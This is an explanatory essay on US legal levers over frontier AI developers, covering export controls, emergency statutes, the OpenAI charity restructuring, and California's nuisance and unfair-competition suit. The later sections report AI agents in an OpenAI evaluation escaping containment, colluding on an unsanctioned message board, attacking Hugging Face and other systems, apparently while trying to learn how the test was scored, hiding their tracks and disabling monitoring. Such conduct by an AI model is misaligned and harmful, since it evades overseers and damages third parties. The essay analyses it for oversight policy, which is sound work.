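Export law has been applied to AI chips for longer and in more conventional ways. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips and the equipment for making them. "Is informed" letters are part of that system, and BIS sent them to Nvidia as recently as 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). In April of that year the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China, and the company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold stock and commitments. By August officials had agreed to let the sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop that the bureau that stopped Fable was letting China buy advanced chips "in exchange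 for a cut of the take".

Export controls suit chips much better than chatbots. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that they work only where there are physical chokepoints, since inspectors can track goods by serial number. Very few companies can make the best chips, and a large training run needs tens of thousands of them. The June order shows that R Street's rule is slightly too strong, because a model that runs only on its developer's servers is also a chokepoint, and Anthropic turned its model off in hours. The rule does hold for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall released weights even if the government orders it to.

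Chip controls can slow a foreign developer considerably. The model in the earlier example needed 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, training the model would take about 70 days with 50,000 chips but nearly two years with 5,000, by which time it would be out of date.

Companies in China could get around export controls on chips by renting chips in other countries over the internet. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times (2026) that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access to chips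 abroad entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

The November rule also shows that Commerce had alternatives to a private letter. It requires a license for the chips themselves, which are plainly exports when they leave the country, so it does not depend on treating remote access as an export. The rule is public, and it was issued as an interim final rule, which can take effect before an agency has answered public comments. Mayer Brown suggests a similar approach for models, in which BIS would publish temporary controls on any model above a stated level of ability. Developers could then tell in advance whether the controls would apply to them.

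Even well-designed chip controls have limits, because smugglers get around them and better training methods reduce the number of chips a company needs. Controls also need inspectors, and BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind estimated in January that China was about six months behind the United States at the frontier, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). On July 17 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which CNBC judged to have largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. A lead that short gives governments little extra time to prepare.

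A more basic problem is that export controls on chips do not slow a developer that trains its models in the United States, and may help it by holding back competitors. Yet nearly all the incidents of 2026 that alarmed American legislators involved models from American companies.

### Two other emergency statutes

The Defense Production Act would have been a poor substitute in June. Congress wrote it to increase industrial production, and none of its main powers lets officials stop a company from selling its product. In a different emergency, officials could use it to demand information about a dangerous model, or perhaps to put their own contract for access ahead of other customers', which would have helped CISA when it was waiting for Mythos. Hegseth's threat against Anthropic showed that a president could also use the act to push a developer into supplying more than it thinks is safe.

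The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president prohibit transactions that involve some foreign interest, but only after declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The act reaches further than export law in one respect, because the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services. But it has an exception for "informational materials", which Congress added to protect the free exchange of ideas. Federal judges blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020 partly because of that exception, and a developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials too. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the act is an even shakier basis for the June order than export law. Neither statute would clearly let officials stop an American company from using a dangerous model inside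 the United States.

### Whether the existing powers are enough

Michael and Kessler both speak as if existing powers are enough. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The government learned of a possible danger on a Friday, and the model was unavailable that night. Less than three weeks later it was back with a stronger safeguard, and its developer had promised closer cooperation. The order shows that the executive branch could act even though Congress had not passed a frontier AI law.

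But the order applied to foreigners, and it stopped the model for everyone only because Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. If the company had been able to check passports, criminals with American citizenship could have kept using Fable while a security researcher in London could not. Lutnick reportedly acknowledged that the aim was to withdraw the model, though the evidence is thin: a reporter's post collected by Backlist. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him that the ban meant the model could not stay out, he reportedly answered, "That's the point." A developer that wants to protect itself from another such order now has a good reason to build a nationality check, so these orders are likely to work less well each time officials use them.

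A license requirement for foreign users would also miss some of the worst cases. It would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, which involved no customers, and it would not stop an American employee from giving a dangerous model more freedom than it should have.

Speed also had a drawback, because the government acted before anyone had settled what the evidence showed. The case fits well with Winter and Bullock's prediction that an unprepared government would intervene clumsily. The government had testers at CAISI and people at BIS who knew export law, but no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak has to be before officials step in. Anthropic and several other companies began drafting one only after the order. With such a measure, the government might have asked for the same classifier on June 12 and left the model running, or it might have shown that the danger was real and defended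 its decision far more easily.

The evidence of abuse is suggestive but incomplete. Anthropic was already in a public fight with the Pentagon, Hegseth celebrated the order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. But the warning came from Amazon, which has billions of dollars invested in Anthropic and no evident reason to hurt it, and the government lifted the controls fairly quickly. Officials may have acted in good faith on a report they did not fully understand. However, they could have sent the same private letter, with the same two citations, in bad faith, and neither Congress nor a court could have told the difference in time.

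A published statute with a deadline and a hearing, like some of the halting orders now before Congress, would make that difference easier to see, but it would do less about the threat Michael described in October. A developer that changes its plans because it expects a letter never receives one, so there is no order for a judge to review or decision for a congressional committee to request.

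## Attorneys general as overseers of charities: the OpenAI restructuring

In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California used long-standing charity law, rather than an AI law or an emergency order, to change how OpenAI governs itself, and they put their terms in writing. Charity law applied because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls it.

### Why a charity answers to the state

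Shareholders can sue when a company's directors misuse its money. A charity has no owners, and the people it exists to help are often too numerous or too loosely defined to sue, so state law lets the attorney general sue on their behalf. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general therefore represents "all of humanity" in this case, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

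The central rule is that charitable assets must keep serving their stated purpose. Directors can sell them, but the charity should get a fair price and spend the money on its mission. Blue Cross of California, a health insurer founded as a nonprofit, moved its assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* cites this precedent and notes that OpenAI had pledged its assets "irrevocably" to its mission.

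OpenAI incorporated in Delaware in 2015, so Delaware law governs its directors' duties. It operates in California, whose charity statute covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets there. Either state's attorney general could therefore have gone to court to stop a restructuring, and OpenAI needed both not to oppose it.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 because donations could not pay for frontier models. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, and investors could earn only a limited multiple of their investment. They also accepted that the mission would take precedence over any obligation to make a profit (Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*).

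In 2024 news emerged that OpenAI wanted to drop this arrangement. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, responded that the nonprofit would continue to exist and receive full value for its stake, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). Under the plan OpenAI published that December, a public benefit corporation would run the business. Such a corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The nonprofit would own shares and fund projects in health care, education and science, but no longer control the company.

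Getting full value for the shares would have solved only part of the problem. A charity with billions of dollars but no control over OpenAI could pay for hospitals but not stop the company from releasing a dangerous model. The attorneys general would also have lost most of their influence over the business, because they supervise it through the nonprofit.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reported in January that he had asked how OpenAI would move assets out of the charity. Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyze the deal. Former OpenAI employees, academics and advocates urged both officials to preserve the nonprofit's control.

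On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge after all. The company credited its discussions with the two offices and with civic leaders, so the attorneys general clearly had some effect, though nobody can separate it from that of the public campaign. The announcement left open how much control the nonprofit would really have, and the officials negotiated over that for another five months. Bonta also raised chatbots' harms to children, and in September he said a recent talk with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had "encouraged" him, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

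OpenAI and Bonta's office signed a memorandum dated October 27, and Jennings issued a "statement of no objection" the next day. Each official agreed not to oppose the deal as long as OpenAI kept its commitments. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, a stake worth about $130 billion.

The timing gave the officials much of their bargaining power. OpenAI wanted to raise money and eventually sell shares to the public, and a lawsuit from either state could have delayed it for months. That power shrank once the deal closed, because an attorney general who wants more now has to show that OpenAI broke a promise or that its directors failed in their duties.

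### The conditions and what would breach them

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), disputes go to the state court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. It sets no fines, so Bonta would normally ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. Jennings could bring a case about the directors' duties in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specializes in such disputes. The main conditions are these:

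| Condition | A clear breach | What an attorney general could seek in court |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The company seats a director the nonprofit did not choose | An order canceling the appointment |
| Directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions | Messages show that directors approved a dangerous release to protect revenue | An order to reconsider, or the removal of directors |
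| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release | The company releases a model that the committee has blocked | An order to withdraw the model |
| The nonprofit gives California 21 days' notice of major corporate changes | The nonprofit consents to a change of control without telling Bonta | An order suspending or undoing the change |
| OpenAI meets regularly with Bonta's office and provides timely information | Executives refuse to meet, or withhold information about operations | An order to comply |

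Most real disputes would be less clear than these.

**Directors.** Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, but both it and the shareholders can remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that criticized the original plan, explains that shareholders need a two-thirds vote and can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. This is a small threat to the nonprofit's control for now. If every share voted and the nonprofit used its 26% to protect a director, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for removal. The threat will grow if OpenAI issues new shares and the nonprofit's percentage falls.

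The nonprofit's power to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares, which its own board may give up. Doing so would probably count as a change of control, so Bonta would get notice. A more immediate weakness is that almost the same people sit on the nonprofit's and the company's boards, and they are unlikely to remove themselves for putting profit first.

Suppose a new model has an unresolved security weakness, and a month's delay to fix it would cost OpenAI $1 billion. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh that loss against the danger. OpenAI's directors may not, because they must ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. They could still argue that a quick release serves the mission, since useful AI benefits humanity and a less careful competitor might otherwise take the lead. The mission is so broad that a director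 could make this argument sincerely or use it to disguise a decision made for profit.

An attorney general would therefore need evidence of the directors' actual reasons. Courts usually defer to directors who made an informed decision in good faith, even if it turned out badly. It is easier to prove that a board did not supervise at all. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board apparently had no system for monitoring food safety. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI's safety committee to record its reasons at the time of each important decision, which the memorandum does not require. Such records would make a case much easier to prove or disprove.

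The rule also leaves out decisions that affect safety only indirectly. For example, Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests might conflict with its mission.

OpenAI had to sign a contract giving the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. The committee can require changes, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model passes the company's own risk thresholds. On paper, this power is broader than the halting orders in the FRONTIER Act, because the committee does not need to find that a catastrophe is imminent. It could also act within hours. But the committee has no duty to use the power in any particular case, and an attorney general cannot use it directly.

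The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The first chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The committee's powers must match its practice before the deal. A document from September 2024 apparently describes that practice, but OpenAI had not published the document when Not For Private Gain reviewed the agreements, so the full extent of the powers is hard to establish.

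OpenAI must give California Attorney General Rob Bonta 21 days' notice before a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the nonprofit's special rights, or a move of either the company's or the nonprofit's headquarters out of California. Bonta can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. He has no express veto, so if he objected, he would have about three weeks to negotiate or go to court. OpenAI must separately notify him before it materially changes the safety committee's authority. These terms do not require OpenAI to notify him of a dangerous test result, a serious incident or the closure of a safety team.

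**Continuing access.** Senior executives must be available to Bonta's office every quarter, and more often as needed, while members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". That phrase could cover a great deal, but a company could satisfy it literally with a slide presentation that reports only good news. A judge would have to decide how much detail it requires.

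### Verdicts on the deal

Bonta said he had secured concessions ensuring that charitable assets serve their intended purpose and that OpenAI will prioritize safety (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Delaware Governor Matt Meyer welcomed the agreement for keeping OpenAI a nonprofit (Delaware Office of the Governor, *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI*, 2025). This is true of the parent but could mislead, because the business under it is for-profit. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware defended the deal more carefully, saying it leaves a nonprofit in control while letting OpenAI compete in a fast-changing market (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025).

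Eyes On OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent charity, as in the Blue Cross case. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of the coalition, told CalMatters that the overlapping boards created "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, thought the deal gave the safety committee a "pretty active role" but wanted to know who would serve on it and how closely they would be tied to OpenAI.

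An independent charity would have had fewer conflicts of interest but might have had less control. With only money or ordinary shares, it could not have blocked a model. The best outcome would have combined the powers in the 2025 agreements with a nonprofit board made up mostly of people who did not also run the company.

Not For Private Gain judged the final deal a substantial improvement on the 2024 proposal but still contrary to the charity's mission. It welcomed the officials' requirement that OpenAI adopt its old charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first. It objected that the nonprofit lost its broader control of the business. It also raised concerns about a warrant that would give the nonprofit extra shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Because the charity would profit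 from very fast growth, its safety committee might be less willing to delay a release.

Before the final deal, Frazier objected to leaving such decisions to two state officials. He doubted that attorneys general have the resources or political will to supervise large companies, and proposed a federal charter for leading AI developers. His concern about resources is partly justified. Jennings could hire a bank to value OpenAI's shares, but a bank cannot judge whether an AI agent could escape an isolated test environment. But a federal charter would carry the same risk of political abuse as a license.

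State officials also have interests other than humanity's. The first commitment in California's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and the memorandum's introduction mentions jobs and tax revenue. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reports that a group linked to the AI industry paid for a burst of advertising in the state's 2026 Democratic primary for attorney general.

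### What happened after the agreements

OpenAI had a year to ensure that a second director of the nonprofit, in addition to Kolter, did not also sit on the company's board. It met that deadline with several weeks to spare by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board on September 9, 2026. California's wording of the condition refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025, but Delaware's summary plainly allows a newcomer. Even with Christiano, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors served on both boards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy group's review of the first year.

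The report card makes many other complaints about OpenAI, but not all of them would be breaches of the memorandum. It claims that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff its safety committee properly, but it does not. The report card also reports that OpenAI has closed four safety teams in about two years, one of them shortly before the Hugging Face break-in. The memorandum does not forbid such closures, although a court might consider them if an attorney general argued that the directors had neglected safety.

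The report card's allegations about conflicts of interest fit traditional charity law better. One concerns a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which, according to the report card, Altman and two other OpenAI leaders held shares. Such a contract can be lawful if directors with no stake in it approve fair terms. An attorney general could demand the records of that approval and ask a court to intervene if the terms favored the insiders at the charity's expense.

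The incidents of 2026 were a harder test because the committee's power to halt a release was no help against the Hugging Face break-in. But the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have required stronger containment or closer monitoring. An attorney general might have a case if the directors ignored warnings or had no working system for receiving them, but a containment failure alone does not prove either.

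Both states have so far asked for information. Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September as part of an investigation into the incidents (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on November 2 that Delaware's justice department had served its own subpoena. A subpoena does not mean the official has found a breach. As of early December, neither attorney general appears to have asked a court to enforce the 2025 conditions.

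Bonta sued both OpenAI's nonprofit and the company in November, but the cover of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not charities. One likely reason is that claims under those laws do not require proof that directors put profit before the mission. Bonta also alleged that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with his office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If Bonta's account is accurate, regular meetings with executives did not give him the facts he needed about the most serious incidents in the company's history. A future agreement of this kind should require incident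 reports and let the state's own experts inspect the evidence.

### Anthropic and companies without a charity

Attorneys general have much less power over a public benefit corporation that no charity controls, such as Anthropic, which is incorporated in Delaware. The term is confusing because in California a "public benefit corporation" is a type of nonprofit, which the attorney general supervises, while in Delaware it is a type of business.

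Delaware law generally relies on shareholders to enforce the duty to balance profit against the public benefit. To sue, they need at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. Members of the public who think Anthropic has neglected its mission cannot sue on that basis, and the statute gives the attorney general no special role in enforcing the duty. Shareholders who want more caution could sue, but most investors have a financial reason to want less.

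Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. This resembles the OpenAI nonprofit's power to appoint directors. But Anthropic said in 2023 that the company itself and some groups of its shareholders could enforce the trust's terms. Anthropic did not take over a charity's business, so it never needed an attorney general's consent to a restructuring, and neither state had occasion to demand promises like OpenAI's.

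A company can also give up its public benefit status. Elon Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped the status by May 2024. In Delaware, shareholders can vote to approve such a change. OpenAI must notify Bonta three weeks before its nonprofit agrees to change the company's mission, but other companies have no such obligation unless they accept one.

Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of any Delaware corporation that abuses its corporate powers. A judge would be very unlikely to dissolve a major AI developer over a disputed safety decision, so this power gives the state little influence over ordinary choices about models. Google and Meta have even fewer formal obligations to the public in their charters than Anthropic does. Their AI models are business assets, and an attorney general who wants to change how they develop those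 models has to rely on laws that apply to any business.

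## Attorneys general and the FTC: consumer protection and public nuisance

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, under its 1872 nuisance statute and its 1933 ban on unfair competition. Both laws apply to any business, whether or not a charity controls it. Other states and the FTC have similar powers, and several of them were investigating or suing AI developers by late 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

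In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of experimental models, and the AI agents running on those models were supposed to stay inside an isolated research environment. Hundreds of the agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's complaint. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), a digest of British press reports, adds that the agents tried to cover their tracks. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

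METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. California's complaint gives the same numbers, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

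The agents' motive could help the state because developers had known for years that models sometimes look for ways to improve a score without doing the task. OpenAI could more easily argue that the attack was unforeseeable if the agents had pursued a goal that nobody could have guessed. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

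Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the complaint describes attacks on databases of widely used code, on public information websites and on a foreign government's health records. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems.

### From subpoena to lawsuit

An attorney general who suspects a violation usually begins with a subpoena. In California, the office can demand documents and testimony before filing a case, and can ask a judge to enforce the demand if a company refuses. Bonta had opened an investigation of the attack by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he was also watching whether the wider industry obeyed state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. He served a subpoena on September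 30 and sued less than seven weeks later.

The state says OpenAI obstructed the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, while OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what Bonta asked for and what he received, but a judge could eventually decide.

Filing a lawsuit also gives the state a stronger way to get information. During discovery, each side can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that withholds evidence. OpenAI's lawyers can ask the judge to keep trade secrets and security details confidential, but they would have trouble justifying a refusal to show them to the state at all. Bonta may therefore learn more from the case than from his subpoena, even if he doesn't win. He needs to learn more because the state makes its allegations "on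 information and belief", meaning that it expects to prove them but does not yet know them firsthand.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or what it counted as a loss of control. An agent briefly visiting a forbidden website and 700 agents attacking another company could each count as one loss of control. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said most of the cases the company had identified were low severity, with little or no impact.

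Pusateri also said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He has a point about the facts. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in a separate lawsuit by four nonprofits against five developers, lists a false report that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police. News coverage cited in the complaint attributes the report to an Anthropic model. But a company cannot normally defend itself by showing that competitors did the same thing, and the Hugging Face attack was unusually large. OpenAI's objection about fairness matters more for future incidents, because competitors have a reason to count their own failures less carefully if the company that admits to 80 is the one that gets sued.

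### Unfair competition

Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, as well as misleading advertising. The state can win by proving that a practice is any one of those three things.

A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. California's computer-crime statute could be that law, but much of it applies only to people who act knowingly. OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack anybody, so the state would have to argue that the company's knowledge of earlier escapes was enough to meet that requirement.

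"Unfair" is less precise, and California's courts have not agreed on a single test for it in cases about harm to the public. Some judges weigh the harm from a practice against its usefulness, while others ask whether it violates a policy the legislature has already adopted. OpenAI could argue that testing dangerous models is useful and often requires removing their safeguards. The state could accept both points and still argue that running such tests in an insecure environment has no benefit over running them in a secure one.

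"Fraudulent" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary fraud cases, because the state must show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on the statement. According to Bonta, OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state can compare those assurances with what the company did. OpenAI's best reply is probably that some of them were too vague to count as factual claims. Courts usually treat "we take security seriously" as a boast, though a statement that somebody watches every test is specific enough to be proved true or false.

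The deception claim may be the state's easiest to prove, since it does not depend on how much damage the agents did. But winning it might improve safety the least, because if a judge ordered OpenAI only to stop misleading people, the company could comply by promising less. To change how OpenAI tests its models, the state will probably also have to win on unfairness or nuisance, or get the change in a settlement.

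The law sets a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, which is the amount the state seeks, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The total depends almost entirely on what the judge counts as a violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if the judge counted the 80 losses of control, and $1.75 million if the judge counted the 700 attacking agents. If the judge counted every misleading message that reached a customer, and there were a million of them, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Judges can impose much less than the maximum, but they do count individual messages. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

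Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, Boone reports. Those profits would be hard to calculate because the experimental models were not on sale at the time of the attack.

### Public nuisance

A factory that pollutes a river is the traditional example of a public nuisance. In California, a public nuisance is something that harms people's health, or interferes with their use of property or enjoyment of life, and affects a considerable number of people at once. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, meaning roughly that its harm outweighs the conduct's usefulness. The state must also show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the nuisance. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets authorized public officials "abate", or end, the nuisance, and a judge can make the defendant pay for the cleanup.

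Proving that OpenAI's tests led to the Hugging Face attack should be fairly easy, since OpenAI has said its agents carried it out. Proving that the tests harmed a large part of the public will be harder, because most of the known damage fell on a few organizations. Bonta argues that the danger extends to anyone with a computer connected to the internet. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) adds that people should not have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". Courts can stop a nuisance before the worst harm occurs, but they generally want evidence that serious harm is likely, and 80 incidents with mostly minor effects could support either side.

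State and local governments have used nuisance law against several large industries, with mixed results. In the opioid cases, much depended on causation. In 2021, a California judge ruled against several local governments because they had not proved that drugmakers' misleading marketing led to improper prescriptions. The next year, a federal judge in San Francisco found that the pharmacy chain Walgreens had contributed substantially to a nuisance by filling suspicious prescriptions, and the company later settled for $230 million. Oklahoma won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson at trial, but the state's supreme court reversed the judgment in 2021, partly on the ground that a manufacturer does not control its product after selling it.

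That reasoning would not help OpenAI much. The company was running the agents on its own systems when they escaped and had not sold them to anyone, so its case is closer to that of the polluting factory than to the sale of a legal drug. A nuisance case over customers' misuse of a released model would be much weaker.

Climate cases show a different difficulty, which is that judges are reluctant to set national policy through a lawsuit. In 2007, a federal judge dismissed California's nuisance case against six carmakers over greenhouse gases, finding that it raised political questions that courts should not decide. Other judges have been more willing, and in 2023 Hawaii's supreme court let Honolulu sue oil companies over what they had told the public about climate change. OpenAI could argue that the pace and risks of AI development are also matters for Congress. California can reply that it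 is making a much smaller request, for one company in San Francisco to contain its own experiments.

California's best precedent is probably its lead paint case. In 2017, an appeals court upheld a nuisance verdict against three companies that had promoted lead paint for home interiors decades earlier, knowing it was dangerous. Bonta likewise stresses what OpenAI knew. But local governments had filed the lead paint suit in 2000, and the companies did not settle until 2019, for $305 million.

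### What a judge could order

Most government cases of this kind end in a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce. Whether by settlement or after a trial, a court order on OpenAI's internal testing could include requirements like these:

- Outside experts try to break out of the test environment before OpenAI puts a new model into it, and OpenAI fixes the weaknesses they find.
- Monitoring runs on separate systems that the agents cannot reach.
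- A test stops automatically if an agent makes an unapproved connection to the internet.
- OpenAI keeps complete records of what its agents do, and reports an escape to the state and to any organization affected within 24 hours.
- An independent monitor inspects the tests and reports to the court every three months.

Each of these requirements responds to a known weakness. Boone notes that OpenAI has reported that agents inside the company suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

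A court order has to specify what testing a company must do, not just tell it to test "responsibly". In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical testing company, to run a reasonable data-security program, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. A specific order is easier to enforce but goes out of date sooner. An order strict enough for the models of 2026 might be useless for those of 2028, so the parties would need a way to change it, such as letting the monitor propose updates for the judge to approve.

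An order could also be too strict. If it kept OpenAI from ever removing safeguards or giving a model internet access, the company could not test some dangerous abilities before release, and customers might be the first to discover them. Few judges or state lawyers could work out the right balance without help, and a good monitor would be expensive and hard to find.

If OpenAI intentionally violated an injunction under the unfair competition law, it could owe up to $6,000 a day for a continuing violation, or about $2.2 million a year. That is trivial for a leading developer, so the judge's power to hold the company in contempt would matter more.

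### Speech, federal law and delay

OpenAI can also raise constitutional defenses, such as free speech. But the encryption rulings of the 1990s protected the publication of programs, and OpenAI would struggle to persuade a judge that breaking into another company's computers is a form of expression. The defense fits the deception claim better, because that claim concerns what OpenAI said. Even so, the California Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, which the state may punish if it is misleading. OpenAI's statements about its own testing are similar.

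Orders to disclose information are more vulnerable to legal challenge. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI challenged a law requiring developers to reveal their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Confidential reports to a court or a monitor would meet much of that objection.

Federal law gives OpenAI limited protection from state claims. No federal AI statute overrides a state's nuisance or consumer law, and Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what their users post, has little to do with a company's own agents attacking somebody else.

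Time may be the biggest obstacle. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could win a lawsuit to prevent an AI catastrophe. Even after an incident, a full trial could take years, and the experimental models of July 2026 would be obsolete by then.

A preliminary injunction would be faster, and California makes one somewhat easier for the government to get. If the government seeks to enforce a law that provides for injunctions and shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the public's interest outweighs the company's. In May 2020, the state and several cities sued Uber and Lyft, partly under the unfair competition law, for treating drivers as contractors. Three months later, a judge ordered the companies to change their practices. The order never took effect, because an appeals court suspended it and in November voters approved an exemption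 that the companies had paid to promote. The case suggests that a court can act quickly, but that a rich company may not have to obey.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be expensive and could force it to change how it designs its models.

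The FTC's ban on unfair or deceptive practices works much like section 17200, and the agency has long used it against dangers that Congress had not specifically addressed. After hackers repeatedly stole customers' data from the hotel company Wyndham, the FTC argued that the company's weak security was an unfair practice. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the agency could bring such a case without first writing a rule on cybersecurity. The FTC could make a similar argument about a developer that fails to contain its agents. However, the hackers injured Wyndham's own customers, while escaped agents may injure people who have never dealt with the developer.

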